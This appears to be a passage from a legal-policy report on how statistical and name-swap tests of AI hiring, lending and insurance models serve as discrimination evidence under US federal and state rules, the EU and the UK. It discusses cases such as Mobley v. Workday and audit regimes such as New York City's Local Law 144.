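The judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert's testimony. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party that calls the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient data and reliably applies a reliable method. Judges commonly ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it produces errors, and whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it.

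An appeals court decision, *EEOC v. Kaplan Higher Education Corp.* (2014), suggests how courts might treat evidence from tests of a model. The EEOC challenged an employer's use of credit checks but had no record of applicants' race, so it had a panel judge race from driving licence photographs. The trial judge excluded the analysis, and the appeals court agreed, partly because the sample didn't represent the applicants and partly because nobody had tested the panel's accuracy. Gaebler and colleagues, who coded race from interview videos, might have met the same objection about accuracy in court. BISG is easier to defend because researchers have repeatedly compared its estimates with self-reported race.

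*Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017) concerned layoffs of older workers. The trial judge excluded a statistician's analysis, partly because the statistician had compared several age groups without correcting for multiple tests. The appeals court ruled that the judge had applied too strict a standard. An expert who runs many comparisons on a model would still be wise to correct for them, since opposing counsel can use the omission to attack the result before the jury.

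Relevance is the hardest requirement for a published audit to meet, because the expert needs results for the same model version, prompt and settings that were used to reject the plaintiff. Vendors retire models, sometimes within a year or two, so a plaintiff should ask early for an order to preserve the model. Placebo comparisons and planted disparities are also useful because they give the judge a measured error rate.

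### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading case on AI screening began in 2023 and concerns Workday, which sells software that employers use to manage applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, alleges that the software discriminated against him on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

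Mobley had applied to Workday's customers, not to Workday, so he needed a theory that made the vendor liable. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, has ruled on the case several times:

| Date | What the judge allowed | What she rejected |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | A second attempt at the complaint | The first complaint |
| July 2024 | Disparate impact claims against Workday as the employers' agent | Claims of intentional discrimination, and the theory that Workday is an employment agency |
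| May 2025 | Notice to other applicants aged 40 or over, who may join the age claim | Workday's argument that their situations differ too much |
| June 2026 | Claims under California law, and a claim about "proxy indicators" of disability | A claim on behalf of Asian American applicants |

The 2024 ruling in Mobley v. Workday matters most to vendors. Title VII and the federal age and disability discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Judge Lin reasoned that if employers had given Workday the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others, as Mobley alleged, Workday was acting as their agent, even though it used software to do that job.

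She also found it plausible that the software had a disparate impact. Mobley said that he had failed every initial screening despite being qualified, and that Workday had trained its tools on biased data. These allegations were enough for a complaint but would be weak as proof. If 2% of all applicants passed the screening, someone who applied for 100 jobs would have a 13% chance of failing every time (0.98¹⁰⁰), assuming the decisions were independent. If 10% passed, the chance would be about three in 100,000. Nobody can tell how unusual Mobley's record is without knowing the overall pass rate, and one man's results can't show whether one group passes less often than another.

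The claims of intentional discrimination failed because Mobley hadn't alleged facts to show that Workday meant its tools to discriminate.

The 2025 ruling created a collective, which people have to opt in to, unlike a class action. It covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and were denied a recommendation. Workday argued that these applicants had applied for different jobs with different employers. Judge Lin thought they shared the central question of whether Workday's recommendation system has a disparate impact on people over 40. The certification is preliminary, so Workday can ask her to reconsider once both sides have the evidence.

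Age claims follow different rules from race claims. An employer can defend itself by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to show than business necessity. If it succeeds, the plaintiff can't still win by proposing an alternative, as they could in a race claim. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held that outside applicants can't bring disparate impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Those rulings don't bind the Ninth Circuit, but they would matter if a case from the Ninth Circuit reached the Supreme Court.

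In June 2026 Workday argued that California's discrimination laws don't protect people in other states who apply for jobs outside California. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this argument "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of every state and of other countries. She ruled on 22 June that Workday could be liable under state law because the alleged conduct took place at its California headquarters, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She dismissed the Asian American claim because the plaintiffs hadn't followed the right procedure to add it, without deciding whether it had merit.

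The disability claim that the judge allowed closely resembles the career-gap example. The plaintiffs allege that the software screens out applicants based on signs of illness, such as gaps in employment history. A name-swap test would not detect such a rule, and the plaintiffs would also have to show that disabled applicants have more gaps.

Workday denies the claims. It says its tools don't make hiring decisions and its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". The second point, if true, would be a good answer to a claim of disparate treatment, but it doesn't answer a claim of disparate impact, because Duke Power's diploma requirement didn't mention race either. Workday also says it tests its products to confirm they don't harm protected groups, which is more relevant, and the plaintiffs will presumably ask to see the results.

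In these rulings, the judge has decided which claims can go ahead, assuming the allegations are true, and whether the applicants over 40 can pursue theirs together. The judge has not found that Workday's software disadvantages anyone. The plaintiffs still have to produce selection rates, show that Workday's recommendations caused any difference, and overcome Workday's defences.

### Which evidence meets which demand

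| Evidence about a model | In a private Title VII case | On the Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Name-swap test | Supports a claim of disparate treatment | Still usable as evidence of intent |
| Selection rates of real applicants | Establish a disparity at the first step | Not enough without proof that a specific practice caused it |
| BISG estimate | Can replace missing records of race, if the judge admits it | The same, with the same need for proof of cause |
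| Documented alternative | Can win at the third step | Fails if its cost or effectiveness is debatable |

The federal retreat has affected the name-swap test least, because agencies still enforce the ban on disparate treatment. Recent models that show a racial gap mostly favour Black names, so a complaint based on such a test could now easily come from a White applicant. But the test alone may not prove intent, because an employer may not know that its model reacts to names, and courts have yet to settle whether relying on the model's score is then intentional discrimination. The dismissal of Mobley's intent claims suggests that plaintiffs will struggle against a vendor that didn't know its model had this flaw. They would have a much better case against a company that saw the result of a name-swap test and kept using the model.

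Selection rates from the employer's own records are the best evidence of a disparity, but they don't identify its cause. The plaintiff's expert should therefore also rerun the model on the same applications with the suspected detail, such as a career gap, removed. A field experiment on human recruiters can't rerun the same decisions in this way.

A Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) estimate is a reasonable substitute when the employer has no record of race, but either side can misuse it. Weighting by BISG probabilities can make a disparity look much smaller than it is, and an employer could present the result as proof that its model is fair. The plaintiff's expert should respond by reporting the full range of disparities consistent with the data.

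A documented alternative is the hardest evidence to produce and, for a race claim under the Office's reading, the most important. The plaintiff needs to show that it works on applicants whose data played no part in choosing it. An alternative that asks the model to score ten criteria separately may also cost a few cents more per applicant than one that asks for a single rating. Under the Office's view, the employer could cite that cost as a reason to refuse the alternative, though a court following the EEOC's former view that "comparably effective" is enough could ignore it.

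None of this evidence shows whether the practice is justified. In court the employer has to prove that, and an employer using a model with no validation study may have little proof to offer. The Office would instead presume the practice is justified, so the plaintiff would have to show that it makes no sense. Behavioural tests could sometimes show this. If a model marks down applicants for a warehouse job because their cover letters contain features of African American English, it is hard to name a plausible reason for the penalty. The employer would probably answer that the practice at issue is screening applications with a model, which is plainly related to hiring, while the plaintiff would say the practice is penalizing dialect. On the Office's reading, the outcome could depend on which description the judge accepts.

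Plaintiffs may never see much of the best evidence. National Law Review advises employers to keep analysing their selection data, but to do so through lawyers so that attorney-client privilege protects the results. Privilege can cover the lawyers' analysis, but not the underlying facts, such as who applied and which applicants the model passed. An employer that wants credit for its testing, as Workday does, may have to give up that protection and let the other side examine the tests.

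## Evidence under state, city and European rules

State, city and European discrimination laws remain in place despite the federal retreat. Some prescribe the test for an automated tool, including the formula. Others let the employer choose a test or skip testing, and leave a court to judge the evidence later.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the most explicit of these rules. Since July 2023 it has barred employers from using certain automated tools to choose among candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight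 than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer can therefore conclude that it needs no audit if its recruiters treat a model's score as one consideration among several.

*The Rules of the City of New York* require auditors to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The ratios are based on selection rates or, if the tool scores candidates, on the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit rule sets no pass mark and requires no significance test.

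In the city's worked example, a tool selects 412 of 797 White candidates and 170 of 390 Black candidates, for an impact ratio of 0.84. That passes the four-fifths rule, but the gap is about 2.6 standard deviations, and about 32 more Black candidates would have advanced at the White selection rate. Only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8, at 0.79. The tool selects 7 of 17, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may omit the ratio for a group this small (under 2% of the data) but must still publish its size and selection rate. Readers are left to calculate significance themselves, which they can do because the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the number of applicants in every category.

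Auditors normally have to use historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real candidates, which may come from several employers. According to Buck (2023), a benefits consultancy, they may use test data if the historical data are insufficient, and employers may not infer anyone's race or sex. The payroll company ADP adds that if an audit uses test data, the employer has to explain why it didn't use historical data. The ban on inference seems to rule out BISG, but at least one published audit used inferred race and sex labels. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* notes that the city would probably class the dataset as test data because the labels were inferred.

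The audits that the law requires cover only race and gender, as *Null Compliance* (2024) points out, so they would miss the age and disability discrimination that the plaintiffs allege against Workday. Buck adds that the law doesn't cover searches of a résumé bank or invitations to apply, which excludes tools that recommend people to recruiters before anyone has applied. *Null Compliance* found 18 published audits among 391 employers. Because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, a missing audit doesn't prove a violation.

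Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective". The city had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. DLA Piper reports that the department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

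### California, New Jersey and Illinois

California's rules on automated decisions in employment make anti-bias testing relevant evidence if someone sues, but they don't require it. The rules took effect in October 2025, after the approval announced in the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). Manatt's *California Regulates AI In The Workplace* quotes the clause, which covers evidence "or the lack of evidence" of anti-bias testing. A court can consider the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and what the employer did about them.

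Mayer Brown (2025) describes this as a defence for employers, but the wording also helps plaintiffs. A plaintiff can use evidence that an employer found a disparity and ignored it, or weaker evidence that the employer never tested. The rules set no threshold and don't specify the kind of test. They require employers to keep data from automated systems for at least four years, which should help plaintiffs reconstruct what a model did. According to CalChamber's *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1*, the rules also cover an employer's agents, including firms that screen applicants on its behalf.

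New Jersey has gone furthest in writing disparate impact into state rules. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025 and keep Title VII's three steps for employment. The complainant needs empirical evidence of a disparity. The Division's original proposal of the same title (2024) defined empirical evidence as evidence that is not hypothetical or speculative. Applicant files, census figures and labour market data can all be relevant.

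The New Jersey rules also cover a practice that will "predictably" disadvantage a group, once the employer has approved or announced it. Running a model on last year's applicants could therefore provide relevant evidence before the model has rejected anyone. An employer would probably object that results from invented applicants are hypothetical, and the objection would have some merit if the invented pool didn't resemble the real one.

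The main dispute was over what counts as a less discriminatory alternative. The state first proposed that an alternative had to be "equally effective", then dropped the phrase. Business groups objected that employers would have to adopt practices that worked less well. The division replied that an alternative must still achieve the employer's purpose but may be somewhat slower or more expensive, and argued that federal law doesn't consistently require equal effectiveness either. Boudjalis (2026), in *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules*, reads the change as a departure from Title VII that weakens the requirements on validity, cost and efficiency. Whichever is right about federal law, a model configuration that reduced a disparity but lowered accuracy by two points would be more likely to qualify as an alternative in New Jersey than under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading. In housing cases,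 the landlord or lender has to prove that no suitable alternative exists.

New Jersey adopted the federal Uniform Guidelines by reference and applied them to every characteristic its law protects, so the four-fifths rule may still apply there if the federal guidelines are withdrawn. Under the state's rules, a hiring tool may cause unlawful disparate impact if the employer hasn't adequately tested it before use, according to ADP's *New Jersey Codifies Prohibitions Against Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025). Testing isn't a safe harbour, though, and Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor notes that an employer may be liable for a vendor's tool even if it took reasonable steps that didn't work.

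An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Cunningham and Witt (2026), it creates a duty to notify people about AI and bans the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions. The ban covers AI that has a discriminatory effect, so a plaintiff needn't prove intent, but the statute prescribes no test, data or threshold. It also forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. This rule seems aimed at hiring decisions, so an employer that estimates race from addresses only to audit its model would probably not violate it, but would be wise to keep the estimates away from recruiters.

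### Insurance and credit

Insurance regulators have written more detailed statistical tests than employment regulators. A 2021 Colorado law bars insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate. A governance rule has applied to life insurers since 2023, and the state extended it to car and health insurers in 2025.

Colorado's Division of Insurance published a draft rule on quantitative testing for life insurers in September 2023. Under the draft, an insurer estimates each applicant's race with BIFSG, which uses first name, surname and address. The insurer then runs a regression to compare approval rates for Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with those for White applicants, controlling for factors such as age and tobacco use. If a difference is statistically significant and at least five percentage points, the insurer must test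 which outside data contribute to it. A similar test applies to premiums, with a 5% threshold.

Unlike New York City's audits, the draft test screens out both chance differences and trivial ones. But the five-point threshold applies to the estimated gap, which can be smaller than the real one when proxies are used. With as much shrinkage as in the earlier surname-weighting example, a real gap of 10 points would be estimated at under 4 and fall below the threshold.

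New York's Department of Financial Services took a less rigid approach in Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024. An insurer that uses AI or outside consumer data for underwriting or pricing should first check whether the system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer needs a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. Even then, it should search for a less discriminatory variable or method that reasonably meets its business needs, and document the search. The three steps resemble Title VII's, but the insurer carries them all out itself, before anyone complains.

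The circular lists several statistics an insurer might use, including the impact ratio, the odds of denial and differences in average scores. It encourages insurers to use more than one, but sets no thresholds. It doesn't require insurers to collect new data on race, but the department expects them to use data they have or can reasonably infer by accepted statistical methods. The circular is guidance on how the department interprets existing insurance law.

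In credit, the clearest recent example is a settlement that the Massachusetts attorney general announced in July 2025, under which Earnest, a student loan company, would pay $2.5 million over its use of AI in lending. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had not tested its models for disparate impact. She also alleged that Earnest had automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest did not admit the allegations but agreed to test its models and keep written policies on fair lending.

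The two main allegations need different evidence. The college default rate is a neutral variable, so the state would have to compare outcomes by race and check how they change when the variable is removed from the model. A name-swap test would miss its effect. The immigration rule is easier to test, since changing only the applicant's status would reveal it. The settlement binds only Earnest, but in it the state treated a failure to test as part of the wrongdoing. The state relied partly on its own consumer protection law, which the CFPB's later removal of the federal effects test doesn't change.

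### Colorado's change of approach

Colorado's general AI law of 2024, which never took effect, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out impact assessments. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the change as a shift from internal governance to notice and consumer rights.

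Under the new law, a company must tell people when it uses automated technology that materially influences a decision about, for example, a job, a loan or a home. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the technology's role. The person can then ask the company to correct wrong data and to provide human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law requires no bias test and sets no threshold. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the law covers more systems than California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day but apply only when technology substantially replaces human decision-making.

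Several provisions could still produce evidence of discrimination. Companies must keep records for three years, and these may include the system's version number and a log of changes, which would help an expert test the same version that rejected a plaintiff. Developers must disclose known limitations and risks to the companies that use their products. The state's existing discrimination laws apply, with liability divided according to fault between the developer and the company using the product. Neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other. Goodwin expects these liability rules to encourage the testing that the legislature no longer requires.

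The law excludes a general chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for such decisions and its usage policy forbids them. It also excludes a tool that only summarises information for a human reviewer, without giving a score or recommendation. However, the tests of résumé summarisers in *Bias in the Tails* showed that summaries aren't necessarily neutral.

### Indirect discrimination in Europe

The European Union's legal term for disparate impact is "indirect discrimination". It occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. Race and sex have their own directives, and another covers religion, disability, age and sexual orientation in employment. Direct discrimination, the counterpart of disparate treatment, means treating someone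 less favourably on one of these grounds. An employer can justify it only in narrow circumstances.

Under European rules, a claimant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The employer must then prove that there was none. This favours claimants more than the American rule, under which the plaintiff has to prove the disparity itself.

Statistics can establish the presumption, but EU law doesn't set a ratio that the disparity must meet. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule requiring employees to have two years' service before claiming unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The court thought that this didn't, on its face, show a considerable difference, but added that a smaller disparity could be enough if it persisted for a long time. Evaluators would need more than one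 audit to show persistence, and repeated audits of successive versions of a model might do so.

Two rulings by the Court of Justice help claimants who lack statistics about an employer, as they often do. In *Danfoss* (1989), women at a Danish company earned less on average than men under a pay system that nobody outside management could follow. The Court held that the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected applicant has no right to know whom the employer hired, but that a refusal to disclose any information can count towards a presumption of discrimination. An employer that can't explain its model's scores could similarly have to prove that the model does not discriminate, although *Danfoss* still required a difference in average outcomes.

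In December 2020, a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's algorithm for ranking riders was indirectly discriminatory. The algorithm ranked riders by reliability, and those with higher rankings chose their shifts first. It marked down riders who missed a booked shift without cancelling in time, whatever the reason, so it penalised strikers along with people who had failed to turn up. Like the career-gap rule, the algorithm would have passed a name-swap test.

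Some national courts also accept situation testing, the European term for a paired audit. France's highest court admitted such evidence in a criminal case in 2002, and in 2006 parliament added to the penal code that discrimination is an offence even if the victim asked for the job, flat or service only to expose it. Situation testing is particularly useful in France, where the law tightly restricts data on ethnicity and selection rates by race are seldom available. But the 2006 provision covers people who actually made a request, so invented applicants probably fall outside it.

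A 2018 Finnish precedent is closer to a test of a model. The country's discrimination tribunal ruled against a lender whose scoring system used sex, first language, age and place of residence. The tribunal noted that the applicant, a Finnish-speaking man, would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. This comparison is a counterfactual test on one real application. Because the system used those characteristics as explicit inputs, the test did not depend on what a name conveys.

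### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems as products and adds duties that apply before they reach the market. It classes AI for recruitment, credit scoring, and life and health insurance pricing as high-risk. Providers of such systems must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. The Act sets no impact ratio or margin for these requirements, and providers of hiring and credit systems generally check their own compliance.

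European data protection law restricts the use of data on race, health and religion, but the Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and they adopt safeguards. That could give them real group labels where an American company would have to rely on BISG.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Goodwin notes that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay parts of the Act, and the agreed date for hiring, credit and insurance systems is 2 December 2027. The equality directives apply in the meantime and will continue to apply afterwards.

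### The United Kingdom

The UK's Equality Act 2010 uses much the same definitions and a similar shift in the burden of proof. Its most useful case for language models is *Essop v Home Office* (2017), in which civil servants had to pass a general skills test before promotion. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3% of the White candidates' rate, with only a 0.1% likelihood that chance explained the gap, and nobody knew the reason for it. The Supreme Court held that the claimants had to show that the test disadvantaged their group, but didn't have to explain why. Someone suing an employer over its use of an opaque model could rely on the same reasoning, whereas the Office of Legal Counsel would require the claimant to identify a specific cause from the start.

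In direct discrimination cases, British courts have often asked whether the person would have been treated the same way but for the protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of pensionable age swim free, which then meant women from 60 and men from 65. A 61-year-old man had to pay, while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords held that this was sex discrimination, although the council had meant only to help pensioners. An employer that didn't know its model's outputs depended on race would therefore have a weaker excuse in Britain than it might under Title VII.

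The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, reports in *Fairness, bias and discrimination* that most of the recruitment tools employers used ended with an optional question about demographics. The answers can supply group labels for monitoring. In a 2024 report on suppliers of recruitment software, the ICO found that some tools inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity, sometimes from a name alone. It considered these inferences too inaccurate for monitoring bias, a much stricter view than that of the American insurance regulators. The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* suggests that AI could, for example, remove location or ethnic background from CVs, although other clues to a candidate's background would remain.

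### The rules compared

| Rule | What it tests | Data | Threshold | Who tests | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Impact ratios by sex and race | Historical, or test data if insufficient | None | Independent auditor, yearly | In force, weakly enforced |
| California employment rules | Any anti-bias testing | Unspecified | None | Employer, by choice | In force |
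| New Jersey disparate impact rules | Group disadvantage, then alternatives | Applicant files, census, labour market | Four-fifths, through the Uniform Guidelines | Complainant, then employer | In force |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Discriminatory effect of AI | Unspecified | None | No required tester | In force |
| Colorado insurance rules | Gaps in approvals and premiums | BIFSG estimates | Significant, and 5 points or 5% | Insurer | Governance rule in force; testing rule issued as a draft |
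| New York insurance circular | Adverse effect, then alternatives | Data held or inferred | None | Insurer | Guidance in effect |
| Massachusetts settlement | Disparate impact of lending models | Lender's own records | No general figure | Earnest | Binds Earnest only |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | No bias test | Version and decision records | None | No required tester | Applies from January 2027 |
| EU equality directives | Group disadvantage or unequal treatment | Statistics; situation tests in some countries | None fixed | Claimant, then employer | In force |
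| EU AI Act | Bias in a system's data | Training, validation and testing data | None | Provider | High-risk duties due December 2027 |
| UK Equality Act | Group disadvantage or unequal treatment | Statistics, comparisons of individuals | None fixed | Claimant, then employer | In force |

Eight of these eleven rules depend at least partly on how groups of people fare under a practice. Most published evaluations of language models instead report name gaps, as the tests of bicycle prices, pain management and fourteen hiring models did. The study of Texas teaching applications is unusual in reporting both name gaps and group outcomes. A company therefore learns little from a reassuring name-swap result for the model it uses about whether it meets most of these rules.

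A name-swap test would count most in a European or British claim of direct discrimination, because it comes close to testing whether the applicant would have been treated differently but for their ethnicity. The employer's ignorance is no defence. The claimant would still have to show that the model reacted to ethnicity and not just to an unusual name. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a lender had asked people born outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries for extra identification, and the Court of Justice refused to treat country of birth as equivalent to ethnic origin. An employer could argue the same about names, which is a reason to test several cues. European law is more willing than American law to allow a claim without an identified victim. In *Feryn* (2008), the Court of Justice held that an employer's public statement that it wouldn't hire immigrants was direct discrimination, although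 no rejected applicant had come forward, and it let countries allow equality bodies to bring such cases.

In California, a name-swap test would qualify as anti-bias testing, but a plaintiff could argue that it was too narrow if the employer had never compared selection rates. In Colorado, developers must disclose their products' known limitations from January, and a developer that found its product treated names differently would have difficulty leaving that out. Under the EU AI Act, a provider could reasonably use such a test to look for bias, along with an examination of the data.

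New York City's rules allow a vendor to present a name-swap test as a comparison of selection rates. Suppose a vendor with no historical data builds a test set of 100 résumés, 35 of them with career gaps, and submits each under a group A name and a group B name. The model from the earlier example, which rejects everyone with a career gap, passes 65% of both groups, so the published impact ratio is 1.0. Its ratio among the real applicants in that example was 0.625. The audit would still contain every figure that the city's formula requires.
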